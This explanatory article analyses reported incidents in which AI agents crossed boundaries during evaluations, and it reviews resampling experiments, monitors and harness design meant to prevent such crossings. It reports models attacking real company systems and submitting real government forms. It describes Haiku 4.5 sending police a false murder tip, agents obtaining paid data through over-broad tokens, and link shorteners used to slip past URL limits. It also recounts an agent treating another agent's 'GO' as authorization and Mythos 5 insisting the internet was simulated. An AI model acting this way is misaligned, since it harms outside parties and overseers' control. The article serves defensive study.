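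Live monitoring is meant to catch what the checks miss. Anthropic built a classifier that watches for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects one of these, it ends the task, alerts a person and blocks the action before the harness runs the tool call. In Anthropic's September tests, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Because the company built the monitors after those incidents, the tests don't show how well they would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

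### Forms, fees and a false police tip

A sealed environment is no use for testing whether an agent can search the web or fill in a form on a real site. After the cybersecurity runs, Anthropic's review moved on to tests that use live websites by design, as well as to internal use of Claude and to training environments with internet access, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. The company published the results on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four groups:

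- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool that loads web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it doesn't name the organisations.

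Two of the form cases involve problems that the car-hire firm would recognise. Search Engine Journal reports that in the first, an unreleased research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. It could do this because the live form was still within reach. If the network had been closed, the run would simply have failed.

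In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. It apparently didn't mean to break the instruction. An instruction such as "Fill in every field but do not submit" relies on the model to judge which click is the last one. A harness that blocks the outgoing submission wouldn't depend on that judgment.

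On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near a street mentioned on the page, but the page didn't describe any suspect. Search Engine Journal adds that the instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't forbid submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though it says this view may change.

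The police department's spam filter caught the message before it reached an investigator. The department was angrier about how long Anthropic took to report it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* quotes a department statement calling the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic did not find the submission until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and took another nine days to tell the police. The website could not tell that the message came from a test, so only Anthropic could have recognized it early.

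In another case, Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, then exploited a flaw on the server to run its calculations there. Mythos 5 twice obtained data that normally costs money by using access tokens that government websites give to visitors' browsers. Those tokens evidently allowed more than the pages needed, much as the PocketOS domain token did, so the site owners share some of the responsibility. But a person who reached a payment page would usually understand that they were supposed to pay.

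The link shorteners show that a rule can be enforced correctly and still fail to serve its purpose. Anthropic limits the length of the addresses that some of its page-loading tools accept, partly to prevent injection attacks. Several models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5, used a short link in place of a long address. The limit applied to the address the model supplied, but the risk depended on where the request ended up. The car-hire firm would make the same mistake if its firewall checked only the first address in a chain of redirects.

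Anthropic says all these cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins, which seems fair as far as the damage goes. But the agents in the earlier incidents had orders to attack something, while these agents were looking up data and filling in forms, which is closer to what most firms want from an agent. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning the model works around an obstacle when it can't finish the task as given. Many of the cases began with a task that was unclear or impossible.

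### The cutoff of live internet access

In the October report, Anthropic extended its ban on live internet access from some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations to all internal evaluations. The ban will remain until the company has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch this kind of behaviour. It has also dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and limited what Claude can do with tools such as the one that loads web pages. Search Engine Journal notes that Anthropic announced no change in the report to web access in its customer products.

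Customers' agents still use real websites, and tests on a closed network can't fully establish whether they do so safely. Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, so it catches rare errors that a single customer might never connect with one another. If those runs stay offline for long, customers may be the first to encounter the next error of this kind. A team that builds an imitation of a police website also probably won't think to include the strange details that confuse an agent on the real one.

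The case for the cutoff is that any harm from the tests falls on other people's websites. The Philadelphia police, for example, never agreed to take part in one. Repetition makes harm more likely, because an error that occurs once in 1,000 runs will probably reach a real website in an evaluation of several thousand runs. Public benchmarks for web search use the live internet by default, so other developers who run them may well have similar cases in their own transcripts.

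A firm could also let the agent read live pages but not send anything to them. This would probably have stopped the form submissions and the false tip, but it wouldn't have stopped the agents from collecting data without paying, since that mostly looks like reading. For tasks that require sending something, the firm could build imitation forms and make sure they load. If an imitation breaks, the agent should have no route to the original.

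The cutoff is a reasonable temporary measure for Anthropic because the company didn't know how often its agents did these things until it looked, but it would be a poor permanent one. The condition for lifting it is also hard to judge from outside. In Anthropic's tests, its new protections blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew about those cases. It is still scanning transcripts and plans to disclose what it finds, so new cases will be a better test.

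Outside reviewers could help settle this. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four break-ins gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with it. The first term lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If it began with the announcement on 9 September, it would end on 4 November. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in mid-October METR's researchers also received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews.

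METR doesn't seem to have published its findings on the four incidents yet, so almost everything known about which machines were open, and what Anthropic and Irregular had agreed, comes from Anthropic. METR did publish a review on a different subject on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They began before the new terms and didn't have the wider access. Anthropic could have redacted the text or vetoed its publication, though it redacted nothing.

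## Whether agents respect a boundary they are only told about

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) tests whether a different sentence in the prompt, or a different reply from a server, would have kept the models away from real systems in three of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic's researchers edited the transcripts and ran the models again. The original transcripts record what the models did once they were online, but not what they would have done otherwise.

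### How resampling works

Resampling means re-running a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing what it sees. A model that receives the first 500 steps of a transcript is back where it was at step 500, but its choices are partly random, so it may act differently this time. The car-hire firm could resample a run in which its agent deleted a live booking:

1. Cut the log off just before the deletion.
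2. Make a second copy and add one line to the last server response, such as "this account may not change live bookings".
3. Have the model continue from each copy 50 times, with imitation tools, and count the deletions.

The two copies are identical except for the line, so if the model deletes the booking 35 times without it and five times with it, the line probably made the difference.

When Anthropic let a re-run continue for several steps, a Claude model simulated the tool results. A model also graded whether the harmful action took place. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between versions than in any single rate, since a grader that is too strict is too strict with both versions. The transcript before the point where the re-run starts may also already contain misconduct, which the tested model may just continue.

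### Real systems and forbidden systems

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and it described the website as real in its written reasoning. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript with questions, the model agreed in 89% of its answers that the company was real. In 75%, it also claimed to be authorized to access the company's system. It gave an arrangement between the company and the organisers of the exercise as the most likely explanation.

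Anthropic tried adding three pieces of text to the transcript. The first was a public registration record showing that the website belonged to a business several years old. The second was a banner in the output of the business's own system, stating that access was not permitted. The third was a note prohibiting access, written by the operator, the person giving the model its task. The table shows how often the model then acted against the real system.

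| Added text | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Record of a real business | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Banner refusing access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All of these percentages match whole numbers of runs out of 48, so Anthropic probably did 48 runs of each version. If so, the banner cut the more serious actions from ten runs to one. There were none with the operator's note, though a true rate of 6% would still produce no cases in 48 runs about one time in 20.

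The registration record made little difference because Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real. Its mistake was about permission. Only 1.5% of re-runs contained reasoning that questioned who owned the system or who had authorized the attack. But when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

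An API can therefore help by including what the caller is allowed to do in its responses. If the car-hire agent reaches the live host, the server could refuse the request and return this:

```
environment:  live
access:       agent accounts may not read or change bookings here
next step:    stop and report this to the developer
```

The first line alone probably wouldn't have helped Opus 4.7 much. It would be more useful to an agent told to work only in staging, which could infer from "live" that the system is forbidden. The second line states this outright, so the agent doesn't have to infer it.

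Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks an action and tells the model why. After a block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. These experiments were limited, but they suggest that models respond differently to being stopped and that an explanation can't replace the block.

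Another weakness of a banner is that an agent may accept permission from the wrong source. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. The car-hire firm should let text in a server's response narrow the agent's permissions, but widen them only through the credential.

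### What made the research model stop

In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it recognized a real company. Anthropic resampled from that point and counted how many times the model stopped within ten actions.

| Change | Stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details edited to look fake | 0% |
| Reasoning starts with a claim that the internet is simulated | 0% |
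| Reasoning starts with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Reasoning starts with a claim that the target is real | 100% |

In the last three rows, Anthropic wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model always stopped once its reasoning included the claim that the target was real, but it seldom reached that conclusion from the company's name alone. The car-hire firm can't rely on this as a safeguard, because the firm writes the prompt and the model normally writes its own reasoning.

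The 5.5% figure doesn't show how long the attack would usually have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, half of the runs would end within about 120 more actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they are strongly correlated, some runs might never stop. In either case, the model could do a lot of damage in 120 actions.

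When Anthropic replayed the model's earlier deliberation and showed it only unambiguous signs of the real internet, the model never attacked the real targets. But it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated, and it could have mistaken another real system for a simulated one.

### A permitted way to abandon the task

Anthropic then gave the research model new instructions that allowed it to end the task with a specific command if a failure in its environment had made the task impossible. It had to give a valid justification and would not be penalised.

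The model abandoned the task within four turns in every re-run that started from the point where it found that its target had shut down. In re-runs that started later, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. The exit apparently works best at the first obstacle, before the agent has begun to pursue an alternative.

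OpenAI found a similar link between impossible tasks and misconduct. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward models during training for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

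For the car-hire agent, the exit could be a tool called `stop_and_report(reason)`, with a line in the prompt saying that using it is an acceptable result. If staging is down, the agent then has a permitted next step that doesn't involve the live database. Someone should test the tool before the run, since a faulty harness kept the early version of Opus 4.6 from ending its task. Requiring a reason also lets the developer see whether the agent is giving up too easily.

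### Why clearer evidence did not stop Mythos 5

Mythos 5 was the hardest of the three models to influence. When it was about to commit to publishing a harmful software package, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of re-runs in which it mentioned in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

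Only an unambiguous statement stopped the model. When Anthropic added one line to a tool result, identifying the host as live, on the public internet and not an imitation, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of re-runs, however, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

Questions were much less effective. When Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might be harmful, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

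Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that a system was real when it saw that evidence without the rest of the transcript. Separate copies of the model, looking at one tool result at a time, judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its reasoning at only 1% of its actions. Withholding context can also help a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the messages, tool calls and results. However, the same monitor caught the internal research model only because of what that model had written in its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning doesn't always help.

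Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended heavily on how recent it was:

| Position of the reminder | Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Last thing in the context | 90% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and observed the same pattern in the other two incidents. A few turns of the model's own activity weakened the effect of an instruction it had obeyed at first, so infrequent reminders may not be enough.

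The car-hire harness could instead repeat the limit after every tool result, which uses a few dozen tokens each time. It should probably add the limit as a message from the user, as Anthropic did, because models may give more weight to the operator than to text in a server's output. The Opus 4.7 results are weak evidence for this, since the operator's note was also more forceful than the banner. A fresh reminder still failed in 10% of the re-runs.

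### Simulated tests across models

Resampling starts from one model's transcript, so it gives little evidence of how often other models would get into the same situation. Anthropic therefore built new simulations in which an auditor model creates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

One scenario is a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Another scenario is ordinary software, data and operations work that an agent can't finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its isolated runtime. That work is closer to what the car-hire firm wants from an agent.

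| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the runtime's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its runtime, but its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6 (70%) than for Mythos 5 (59%). The newest models try to cross the boundary far less often, but their results in the hacking exercise are less encouraging. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better there than Mythos 5, but worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in the coding work but still did serious harm in a third of the hacking runs, so a good result in one setting doesn't carry over to another.

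Results varied similarly when Anthropic replayed the incidents with other models. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every re-run at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, but almost never declined at the corresponding point in the research model's transcript. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in roughly 75% to 85% of re-runs in all three incidents.

In every run with severe harm, the model believed that part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people it dealt with for bots or actors. The model was right that something was fake, because Anthropic had built a simulation. The auditor's messages can also read as if a model wrote them, which would help a model notice the simulation.

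This makes the 82% hard to interpret. A model that behaves badly only in obvious simulations might be harmless at work. But in two of the real incidents, the models also wrongly described the real internet as simulated, so even a model that respects systems it believes are real could damage a real one by mistake. The car-hire agent could easily confuse the two, because its staging database began as a copy of the live database.

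### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI claims a much larger effect from its own instructions and harness. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during the same kind of evaluation. According to its August post, this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt (the text a developer places before the user's task).

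OpenAI's technical report on the incident repeats the claim, but one passage is more cautious. It describes "preliminary experiments" in which the tendency can fall to less than 1% of the baseline, and it names Codex's harness instead of ChatGPT's. The baseline used the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI gives its research models.

The 1% is relative to that baseline, so if a model had compromised infrastructure in half of its runs before, it would now do so in fewer than one in 200. The passages don't give the baseline rate or the number of runs, and "can drop" might describe the best of several results. More importantly for the car-hire firm, OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, but a production harness may also offer different tools or handle failures differently. The result supports using a well-developed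 production setup for agents, but it doesn't show that a sentence in a rule file would reduce misconduct a hundredfold.

### What outsiders have checked

No independent group seems to have published a replication of these experiments. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it, but re-running it is difficult for outsiders because the cyber filters on several of Anthropic's public models trigger within the first 7,000 tokens of these transcripts. A researcher would need access to the models without those filters.

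METR's recent work on Anthropic's models covers other questions. Before Claude Opus 5.5's release, METR (2026) tested its effect on AI research but didn't assess its alignment. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a risk report without running experiments. METR published another report on 5 November about AI research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour in the OpenAI incident, but the hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI.

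*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares stated and enforced limits for agents that work with data shared between companies under contract. Protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the duty to protect them was stated only in the prompt, and in none when software applied that duty to the tool calls. The first result is nearly inevitable, since a model has to receive a field before it can follow an instruction about it. The enforced rule did not stop sensitive values outside the named fields, which got through in all seven cases.

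Lee and Lee also cite a study of Model Context Protocol tools that is closer to the car-hire firm's problem. With only a general instruction in the prompt, agents made unauthorized tool calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered this to between 4.0% and 37.0%. Hiding the other tools from the agent lowered it to 0%.

### Two readings of the results

The models in Anthropic's incidents mostly had no stated boundaries, because their prompts left the scope open. When Anthropic added a clear prohibition, Opus 4.7 left the real company alone, and a fresh reminder stopped even Mythos 5 nine times out of ten. A developer who trusts stated boundaries can therefore argue that the incidents show what happens when nobody states the limit.

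Training also seems to help. Anthropic trains some models on tasks that contain a legitimate obstacle and reward the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. That training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and employees found the final version much more usable. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of them scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), against 4.1 for the released model. This suggests that the weakest results in the assessment come partly from a training decision that Anthropic can reverse.

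On the opposite reading, all of these measures make violations less frequent without ruling them out. Lee and Lee make this point about OpenAI's hundredfold reduction. The rate of violations also depends on things the car-hire firm can't fully control, such as how recently the agent saw the rule, which model it uses and whether another agent has posted a "GO". Anthropic measured the effect of its reminders in situations it already understood, and it admits that its pre-release tests hadn't revealed misconduct this severe.

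The second reading fits the evidence better when the firm is deciding whether an agent may hold a live key. Suppose an agent deletes live data by mistake in one job out of 1,000, and the firm runs 200 jobs a day. The firm would then have an accident every five days on average. If a better prompt made accidents a hundred times rarer, it would have one about every 500 days. That may be acceptable if staff can restore a booking from yesterday's backup. But if the agent's key can also delete the backups, a single accident could still put the firm out of business.

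The first reading is more convincing for systems that the firm can't lock, such as the insurer's website with no test version. There the firm can only control how well it states the limit, and Anthropic's results give it good reason to write down what the agent may do, repeat it close to each action and provide a way to stop.
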